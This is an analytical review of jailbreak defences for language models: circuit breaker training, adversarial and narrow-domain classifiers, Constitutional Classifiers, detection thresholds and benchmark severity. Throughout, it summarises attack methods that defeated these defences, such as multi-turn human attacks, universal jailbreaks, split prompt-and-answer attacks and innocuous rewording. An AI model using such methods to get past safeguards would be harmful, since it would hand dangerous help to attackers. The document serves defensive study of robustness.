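Chua and colleagues also trained the two models so that harm and refusal signals would rise together, both while the models read a request and while they answered it. Average attack success across four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models did not refuse harmless requests more often. This drop would be expected if a weak link between the two signals were a major cause of jailbreaks, but the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which could account for some of the improvement.

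The experiments make it likely that both mechanisms exist and that the type of attack determines which one matters. They don't establish how either mechanism varies with severity, because the attack studies did not grade their requests by severity and the studies with graded requests did not measure the harm signal under attack. A direct test would apply the same jailbreaks to mild and grave versions of each request and record both signals. If the harm signal remained higher for the grave versions but the model complied equally often with both, the jailbreak would have broken the link between the harm signal and refusal, and greater severity would no longer make the model more likely to refuse.

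## Circuit breakers and refusal training

A model's internal harm signal often returns once it has begun to answer a jailbroken request, and circuit breaker training takes advantage of this. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, so it offers little protection after an attacker has got the model to start complying. Circuit breakers instead make the harmful answer incoherent. They might work better against serious requests, because the harm signal seems stronger for those than for minor ones. But the model isn't trained to treat the two differently, and the published results give little sign that it does.

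### How circuit breaker training works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and applied it to two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The training uses two sets of text, a harmful set and a retained set. For the harmful set, the researchers had a model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then removed examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, because they planned to test on it. The retained set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

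Llama 3 needed two adjustments because it already refused many harmful requests. Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to the retained set so that the model would keep refusing. They also included harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them, because a request might have triggered a refusal and kept the model from entering the internal state that the training was supposed to change.

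During training, a frozen copy of the original model and the version in training read the same text, and the method compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations).

The original and new activations start out identical, so their similarity and the loss are both 1. Training turns the new activations until they are perpendicular to the original ones and the loss reaches zero. The model can then no longer follow the steps that led to the harmful answer. In a typical attack, it starts to comply and then switches to meaningless text.

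For retained text, the loss is

retain loss = distance between the new and original activations,

which grows whenever the training disturbs the way the model handles harmless text. The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

total loss = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + *α*(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss,

where *α* is a constant. For Llama 3, *α* was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The weights on the two losses therefore started at 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finished at 5 each. Early training mostly disrupts the harmful states, and later training puts more weight on preserving the harmless ones.

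These formulas do not include severity. The rerouting loss for any activation is at most 1, whether the text describes a pathogen or an insult. A developer could easily multiply each example's loss by a severity score, but Zou and colleagues did not. In their version, severity can matter only indirectly, through which harms the training data cover and how distinctly the original model represents them.

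### Results overall and by harm category

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench with plain requests and nine kinds of attack. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests from real users.

| | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
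| Harmful answers, average of nine attacks | 78.9% | 10.3% | 40.9% | 4.1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Llama 3's resilience gap shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 2.9, and its score on a test of general ability barely changed. The main drawback was that it refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. Another version, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other methods and gave no harmful answers under eight of the nine attacks.

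These averages cover harms ranging from harassment to chemical weapons. To find out how much the protection depends on the training data, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful set into six categories, trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each, and tested every version on all six. Each version did well on the category it was trained on. Its performance on the other categories depended largely on how closely they resembled its training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

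This is good evidence that coverage matters. If training had taught Llama 3 to react to severity in general, the choice of category should have mattered much less. But in the same experiment on Mistral, protection carried over fairly well between categories, so the importance of coverage may vary by model.

The paper also gives results by category for attacks that used altered pictures against a model that reads images. Before circuit breaker training, the attack succeeded on 86.4% of hate speech prompts and the same share of physical harm prompts. Afterwards, it succeeded on none of the hate speech prompts, 18.2% of the physical harm prompts, 18.5% of the fraud prompts and 22.9% of the illegal activity prompts.

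If physical harm is the more severe category, this result goes against the idea that robustness rises with severity. But the percentages imply only 22 prompts in each of the two categories, with four successes in one and none in the other. If four successes were distributed at random among 44 prompts, all four would be in the same category about 11% of the time.

### Stronger attacks on circuit breakers

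The original results proved too optimistic. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved one of the attacks Zou and colleagues used. Its success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama 3. Part of the increase came from generating 20 answers to each request and counting the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Without that change, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%.

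This attack alters the numbers that a model receives in place of words, so it requires access to the model's internals. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, though it is relevant to open-weight ones. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The result shows that circuit breakers don't stop a determined attacker who has the model's weights, but it provides little evidence of how well they work against someone who can only type into a chat window.

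Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced human attackers who could converse with the model but could not see its internals. Up to three people tried each request, with up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and successful attacks took an average of 14 minutes. Six automated attacks, each using a single prompt, together succeeded on 8.3%.

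Cygnet looked almost unbreakable in automated tests, but human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Zou and colleagues had focused on single-turn conversations, so their method did not specifically address the multi-turn attacks used here.

Li and colleagues found that automated attacks were less successful than human attackers in some harm categories, such as harassment. A benchmark that used only automated attacks could therefore distort comparisons between categories by making defenses against harassment requests look unusually robust when people would have broken them fairly easily.

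Several attackers reported that the circuit breaker model produced gibberish when certain words came up. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the defence reacted partly to particular words. If so, it might protect well against requests for severe harm that contain alarming terms, but much less well against those that don't.

Li and colleagues also attacked a model after unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology. Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers partly from this unlearning method. The attackers worked for 240 hours on 43 questions and had a lower success rate than against any of the defences tested on HarmBench. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two success rates, because the attackers had no technical experience in biosecurity and the questions, time limits and grading differed from those used on HarmBench.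 The lower rate therefore does not establish that more dangerous knowledge is harder to extract.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence against circuit breakers. It tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On HarmBench, an automated attacker that learned from the model's responses achieved a 100% success rate against circuit breakers.

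The figure for all 12 defences is less informative about harmful requests than it may appear, because ten of them mainly address prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. The other two, circuit breakers and an optimised safety prompt, mainly target jailbreaks. The safety prompt also failed, with two kinds of attack succeeding 96% and 98% of the time.

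HarmBench includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, so unless the researchers left those out of their sample, the 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers means that the defence failed on severe requests as well as mild ones. Severe requests could still have taken more effort, but Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break.

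### Defending against only one grave harm

A developer might reasonably respond by concentrating on the worst harms instead of trying to block every kind. The large difference Davies reported between biological misuse and other harmful requests suggests that concentrated effort helps. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach by trying to stop models from helping with just one thing, making a bomb.

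The researchers' standard for a harmful answer was much stricter than usual. The answer had to be accurate, add technical details that the user had not supplied, and enable a middle-school student to build a device that could easily kill someone. The researchers judged the answers themselves because a defence could use any automated judge as a filter, block everything it counted as harmful, and get a perfect score without being secure.

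The researchers first tested defences built into the model. They used seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had only their normal safety training, and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had trained to refuse 3,725 jailbreaks from HarmBench, mixed with ordinary data in different proportions. The table gives the range of success rates within each group.

| Attack | Seven models with normal safety training | Three models with added adversarial training |
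|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks | 0–6.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0–2.1% | 0% |
| Automated random search | 0–100% (OpenAI models only) | 0–97% |
| Hand-written prompts about a less familiar type of bomb | 20–100% | 10–60% |

Adversarial training worked well against attacks that resembled the training examples, but all three versions still failed on the less familiar type of bomb. Safety training may miss parts of even a topic as narrow as bomb-making. The hand-written attack's exact success rates are uncertain because there were only ten answers per model, but it succeeded at least once against every model.

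Wang and colleagues then tested five existing classifiers that screen a model's answers or whole conversations. A classifier can block every jailbreak if it is strict enough, so they set each one to catch all the successful jailbreaks they had found and counted how many harmless requests it would then block. If the share was above 5%, they considered the classifier to have failed. Each classifier failed against at least one attack. The best one handled three kinds of attack almost perfectly, but to stop the fourth it would have had to block every harmless request.

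The researchers' own classifier used GPT-4o to read the request and the answer, work through a checklist, and block the conversation if any item raised a concern. It also blocked anything that disrupted the checklist's expected format. Against four kinds of attack, it would have refused only 0.12% of harmless requests. Participants in a public challenge made more than 3,000 attempts to get past it. Six worked, and the researchers used them to improve the classifier.

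The classifier still failed on one of the 321 existing jailbreaks. Because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict, with no adjustable threshold, the researchers could not make it slightly more cautious, and the scoring method treated this one failure as if the classifier had to block every harmless request. The score therefore makes the defence look worse than it was, but the jailbreak worked consistently, so an attacker who found it would not need another.

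The classifier's scores may also have been too favourable, because Wang and colleagues kept revising its instructions in response to the attacks they tested. They also used their own classifier to identify harmful answers in the automated search for attacks on the other classifiers, so the search could not find harmful answers that both their classifier and the one under attack had missed. They report that further changes either made the system less useful or failed to make it more robust overall.

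The study is good evidence that concentrating on one grave harm does not make defence easy. A narrower topic gives a defence less content to recognise, but an attacker can still disguise a request in as many ways as before. The developer must also decide where the topic ends. Wang and colleagues excluded guns, incendiary devices and nuclear weapons, so a defence that met their standard perfectly could still let a model help with some equally grave or graver harms.

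The study by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence about whether a narrow defence is easier than a broad one, because the researchers did not apply the same attacks and strict standard to a wider set of harms. The low success rates for existing jailbreaks and PAIR could mean that the models defended this topic well, or that few answers of any kind would have been detailed and accurate enough to count. The researchers also left circuit breakers for future work and tested models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since built more elaborate defences, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for a few grave topics.

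### How uneven training data could produce uneven robustness

If protection depends on which harms the training data cover, uneven coverage could make models more robust to some categories of harm than others, regardless of severity. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that safety training sets cover some categories more than three times as heavily as others, and they attribute the uneven effects of extra safety training to this imbalance.

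The source they cite for this does not quite support it. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined ten datasets used to test models, not the data used to train them. Fraud was about three times as common as self-harm in those datasets, but Xie and colleagues did not investigate whether the imbalance makes models less robust on the neglected topics. The threefold figure is therefore evidence of a skew in safety tests, and the skew in safety training could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

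The proposed explanation is still plausible, partly because the circuit breaker formulas give every training example the same weight in the loss. If the harmful set contains 300 examples about fraud and 100 about self-harm, fraud has three times as much influence on how the model changes. The larger group will probably also contain more ways of phrasing a request, so a disguised fraud request is more likely than a disguised self-harm request to resemble a training example.

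The effect could be less than threefold. Suppose the attack success rate in each category is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If self-harm requests succeed 10% of the time, fraud requests, with three times as many examples, would succeed 5.8% of the time. The difference would be smaller if many of the fraud examples were near-duplicates, and could be larger if the self-harm examples missed a whole type of request, as seems to have happened with the less familiar bombs.

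A skew in public tests can also carry over into training. Wang and colleagues took their adversarial training data from HarmBench, a test set. If developers do the same, public tests will be poor at revealing the resulting gaps.

Zou and colleagues' experiment, which trained separate models on six categories, is still the best direct evidence that coverage matters. It compares training on a category with not training on it at all, a much bigger difference than three to one. To measure the effect of a moderate imbalance, researchers would need to vary the number of examples in one category while keeping everything else fixed.

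Xie and colleagues' own test has ten requests for each of 44 categories, and they sent all 440 to 56 models without jailbreaks. The models complied least often with requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, at average rates of 9% to 11%. Harassment is usually much less severe than the other two, so even without jailbreaks, compliance doesn't closely follow severity.

Some of the differences between categories probably come from decisions about what models should refuse. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics but refused every request for sexually explicit content, which matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024. Earlier GPT models had refused most requests of both kinds. OpenAI changed its policy on adult advice between those models, although the advice was as harmful as before.

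Researchers could separate the effects of severity and coverage by training a model on equal numbers of equally varied examples of mildly and severely harmful requests, then trying to jailbreak it with both kinds. If the model were still harder to jailbreak on the severe requests, the amount of training data could not explain the difference.

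## Classifiers that guard the gravest topics

A developer can make a system more robust to grave requests even if the model itself treats them no differently from milder ones. The developer adds a separate safeguard classifier for a few topics, such as biological weapons, and relies on refusal training alone for fraud, harassment and other milder harms. An attacker who asks about a covered topic then has to get past both the classifier and the refusal training. Most of the published evidence on this design comes from Anthropic, which sells the systems it tested.

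### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these classifiers, starting with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about which content to block and which to allow. The chemical weapons rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.

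A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category in the constitution. The researchers remove any accidental refusals and vary the examples by translating, rewording and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

The researchers use this data to train an input classifier that screens the prompt and an output classifier that screens the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. During one test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

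Severity affects this process only through the choice of rules. The classifier estimates whether an exchange contains restricted content, not how much damage the content could do, so it applies the same threshold to a crude poison and a nerve agent if the rules restrict both. Robustness should therefore jump where the restricted topic begins instead of rising gradually with severity.

### Tests of the first version

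Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

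An improved version covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the amount of computation by 23.7%.

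The 86% success rate means the model's own refusals did little to stop jailbreaks, even on a topic as grave as chemical weapons. The researchers had already discarded jailbreaks that failed against a model without safety training, so refusal training stopped only about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A second test, on a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming, had a similar result.

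| Defences in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rates are low throughout, probably because many participants reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. Refusal training still stopped only about an eighth of the successful attacks, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. Neither test included milder requests, so neither shows whether refusal training works better on chemical weapons than on fraud.

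In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying in one week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

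The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants received automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week to fix weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, the result shows that a motivated group can break a classifier devoted to one grave topic within days.

### The 2026 successor

The first version screened the prompt and the answer separately, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this weakness. Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker might therefore get past the classifier and receive poor advice, although the gap between the two scores suggests that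 other attacks could harm the answers less.

Anthropic fixed the weakness with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This increased the computation needed for screening by 50%, so Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything, and a more accurate one examines whatever the first flags. False alarms at the first stage do little harm because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

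In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations, much as researchers have done to study harm signals. It costs almost nothing to run because the model computes those activations anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

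The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
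| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. Their one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and none of their jailbreaks got the system to answer all eight questions.

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system had been as weak as the first design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system's advantage over the two intermediate designs could easily be luck. The researchers also changed the guarded model between tests, and at one point they changed the questions and rewards.

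The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes a fall of 87%, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But in the newer paper's measurements, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the fall was closer to a third.

A failure to find a universal jailbreak does not mean that none exists. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 is another reason to treat negative results as provisional.

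### Which layer refused

When a classifier and a model can each block a request, the system's overall refusal rate doesn't describe the model alone. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the two layers separately while studying a persuasion technique. Jordan sent 7,664 plain prompts from public test sets to six models and used the providers' status codes to distinguish classifier blocks from refusals written by the model. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 5.

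| Test set | Blocked by classifier | Refused by model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 18.6% | 71.1% | 89.7% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, so every refusal is a mistake. Opus 5 and the classifier together refused 23.6% of the prompts. The classifier was responsible for about three-quarters of those refusals, and the model refused only 7.5% of the prompts that the classifier let through. Someone who saw only the total might therefore wrongly conclude that Opus 5 was overcautious and needed retraining.

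The same confusion can make a model look safer than it is. Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped 94.3% of HarmBench prompts. Without the classifier, the total could be anywhere from 59.7%, if the model refused none of the blocked prompts, to 94.3%, if it refused all of them. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the same prompts with no classifier blocks. The two totals are similar, but a jailbreak that defeats only the model's own refusals would remove all of Haiku's protection and leave the Opus 5 classifier in place.

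Blocking 17.4% of harmless prompts is a drawback, though these prompts are designed to provoke mistakes and the rate on ordinary traffic should be far lower. Haiku 4.5 also made such mistakes by itself, refusing 32.8% of the same prompts.

The companies differ in how much they rely on classifiers. Across all the prompts, classifier blocks made up 50% of refusals for Opus 5, 12% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for two Gemini models from Google. Jordan did not break the blocks down by topic. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, so the figures don't measure how well each layer withstands an attack.

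### What the deployed classifiers cover

Anthropic's dedicated safeguards cover biology, chemistry and cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system that OpenAI has used for biology. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. In SecureBio's tests, an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant rarely refused requests about evading screening until the biology classifiers were on, which suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection against those requests. Google's low number of blocks in Jordan's study could mean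 that its filters cover fewer topics or have higher thresholds.

In the system card for Fable 5, the report that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic (2026) judged its cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards are about as robust as those of Fable 5.1 and that there is no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin, which means more false alarms. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.

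These assessments can go out of date quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic can fix a known weakness quickly, but weak evidence of how well its safeguards would block a new technique.

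Results outside the guarded topics are more mixed. Compared with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The Fable 5 system card reports some regressions on self-harm and room for improvement on child safety. These changes are mostly small, and the tests differ too much between topics to show how much weaker protection is outside the guarded topics. But the results suggest that stronger protection for biology does not automatically extend to other harms.

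Cyber misuse is harder to separate by topic, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic restricts help partly by type of task. According to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders do routinely, but blocks riskier dual-use work, including some uses it knows to be benign. It also adjusts the safeguards to the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Through the verification programme, vetted security teams can get help that the public version would refuse. Tests of the public version therefore can't show how the same model responds to a verified user who turns out to be malicious.

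Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. A developer with a good classifier may be able to accept a more permissive model, because the classifier will catch much of what the model lets through. But an attacker who gets past the classifier then faces less resistance than a stricter model would offer.

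### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores an exchange, and the developer sets the threshold at which the classifier blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the rate of mistaken refusals.

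Severity should affect the choice. Suppose, for example, that a million conversations touch on a sensitive topic and 100 of them are attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Attacks missed | Legitimate conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 500 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 15 more attacks and blocks 4,500 more legitimate conversations, or 300 for each attack. Moving from medium to low stops four more attacks and blocks 11,250 more legitimate conversations for each one. If a mistaken block costs a user $1 in lost time, the low threshold is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than $11,250 of damage on average. Preventing a scam that costs its victim $500 would justify the medium threshold but not the low one. Preventing help with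 a weapon could justify the low threshold even if very few attackers would manage to use that help.

The break-even point also depends on what happens after the classifier blocks a query. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the safeguards flag a query, the user gets an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. If that reduced the cost of a false alarm from $1 to 20 cents, the low threshold would be worthwhile for attacks that do more than $2,250 of damage.

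Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately strict safeguards, which activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions affected as sometimes comically broad. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly to help with everyday health and educational questions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. A cut that large implies most of the earlier biology switches concerned questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

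Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of getting past a classifier, but they also make the attacker easier to detect. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker will trigger 19 blocks on average before the first success. After the public challenge, Anthropic suggested that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Such monitoring could make a classifier with a modest miss rate much harder to exploit, unless the attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

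### What a narrow classifier leaves open

The main objection to this approach is that attackers can move to whatever the classifier doesn't cover. They might choose an equally grave topic that the developer left out, just as Wang and colleagues left several weapons out of the definition of their bomb-making test. They might also ask about a covered topic in innocent-sounding terms. In the prototype test, many of the most successful participants reworded a forbidden question until it looked harmless, or obtained answers that scored well because of their length.

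Sharma and colleagues reply that many of those answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. They also argue that a complex weapon requires many steps, so an attacker needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their illustrative model uses the best participant's results and gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is

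0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The argument is sound if the attacker needs the model for every step and the steps are independent. If four of the ten steps involve ordinary chemistry that the classifier allows, the chance rises to 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, nearly eight times as high. The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. In the prototype test, participants submitted more than 30 successful answers to the easiest question and only four to the hardest. A single well-protected step could therefore stop a project even if the rest were easy, but only if the attacker couldn't get help with that step elsewhere.

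Anthropic could respond to the objection by covering more topics, since a new constitution is quick to write. But broader coverage seems to increase false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, while the version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The two measurements may not be exactly comparable, but an increase makes sense because each new topic brings innocent questions that look suspicious.

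Another reply is that there are other defences besides the classifier. A risk report from Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and a reward programme for reporting weaknesses alongside real-time classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that covers every kind of harm in Anthropic's usage policy. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to report whether the conversation was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, at a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labelled high-priority. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

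The higher detection rate for high-priority conversations is encouraging, but it measures agreement with another model, not with people. A jailbreak that misleads Claude about a request might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation. The assessment also comes after the answer, so Anthropic can close the account but can't take back what the user has read. Fraud and harassment often involve many separate acts, so stopping a user after the first few can prevent most of the harm. But for a weapon, one complete answer may be enough, so developers block those topics in real time and mostly monitor the rest.

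## Whether mild test requests mislead about catastrophic misuse

Most public tests consist largely of requests that fall well short of catastrophic misuse. They can make protection against the gravest misuse look worse or better than it is, depending on the requests, the judge scoring the responses and whether the test used a jailbreak. For example, if a developer uses a classifier to screen biology requests but not fraud requests, a test made of fraud requests measures only the weaker part of the protection because it never reaches the classifier.

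### Why evaluators use milder requests

Researchers want to publish their test requests and the models' answers so that others can check the results, but they can't safely publish working instructions for a weapon. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses 313 forbidden requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so publishing a jailbroken answer gives an attacker almost nothing new.

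Answers about catastrophic misuse also take a lot of work to judge. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 527 people without subject expertise wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 67 experts were needed to evaluate them. Even this study relied on a proxy, because the researchers could not let anyone carry out a plan to see whether it worked.

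A third reason is that universal jailbreaks may carry over between topics. If they do, evaluators could find one by testing fraud requests and assume it also works on requests about pathogens.

The best recent evidence suggests that mild test requests often can't stand in for catastrophic ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in five grave domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) for *AI Security Leaderboard*, which gives the full results behind FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break these models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The universal jailbreaks they found by random search tended to work in only one domain, while those designed by an expert more often worked in three or more.

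Protection can also change in one domain and not in others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A jailbreak that works for explosives may therefore fail for biology, so evaluators can't assume that one that works for fraud will succeed there.

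### What the common test sets contain

Chen and colleagues had a model label four widely used test sets for severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a rough idea of how mild the usual tests are.

| Test set | Requests labelled | Average severity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 2.4 | 0.55 |

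Common scams are at level 2 on this scale, and help with chemical and biological weapons is at level 3. A set with 60% of its requests at level 2 and 40% at level 3 would have almost the same average and spread as AdvBench, so a set with a low average can still contain serious requests. But the figures imply that at most about 11% of the requests in any of the four sets are at level 4 or 5. The labelling model was told to round up when in doubt, which would, if anything, raise the averages.

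A single success rate for one of these sets therefore gives very little information about requests at the top of the scale. If 5% of the requests were at levels 4 and 5, a defence that blocked all of them could lower the overall success rate by at most five percentage points.

A more basic problem is that some older test sets include requests that can't lead to a harmful answer. Souly and colleagues found a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should never have seen in training. A model that complies will probably invent the answer, but a judge that looks only for compliance will record a serious failure. They also found a question about whether the user has cancer based on "these symptoms", with none listed, and a request for ideas about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places.

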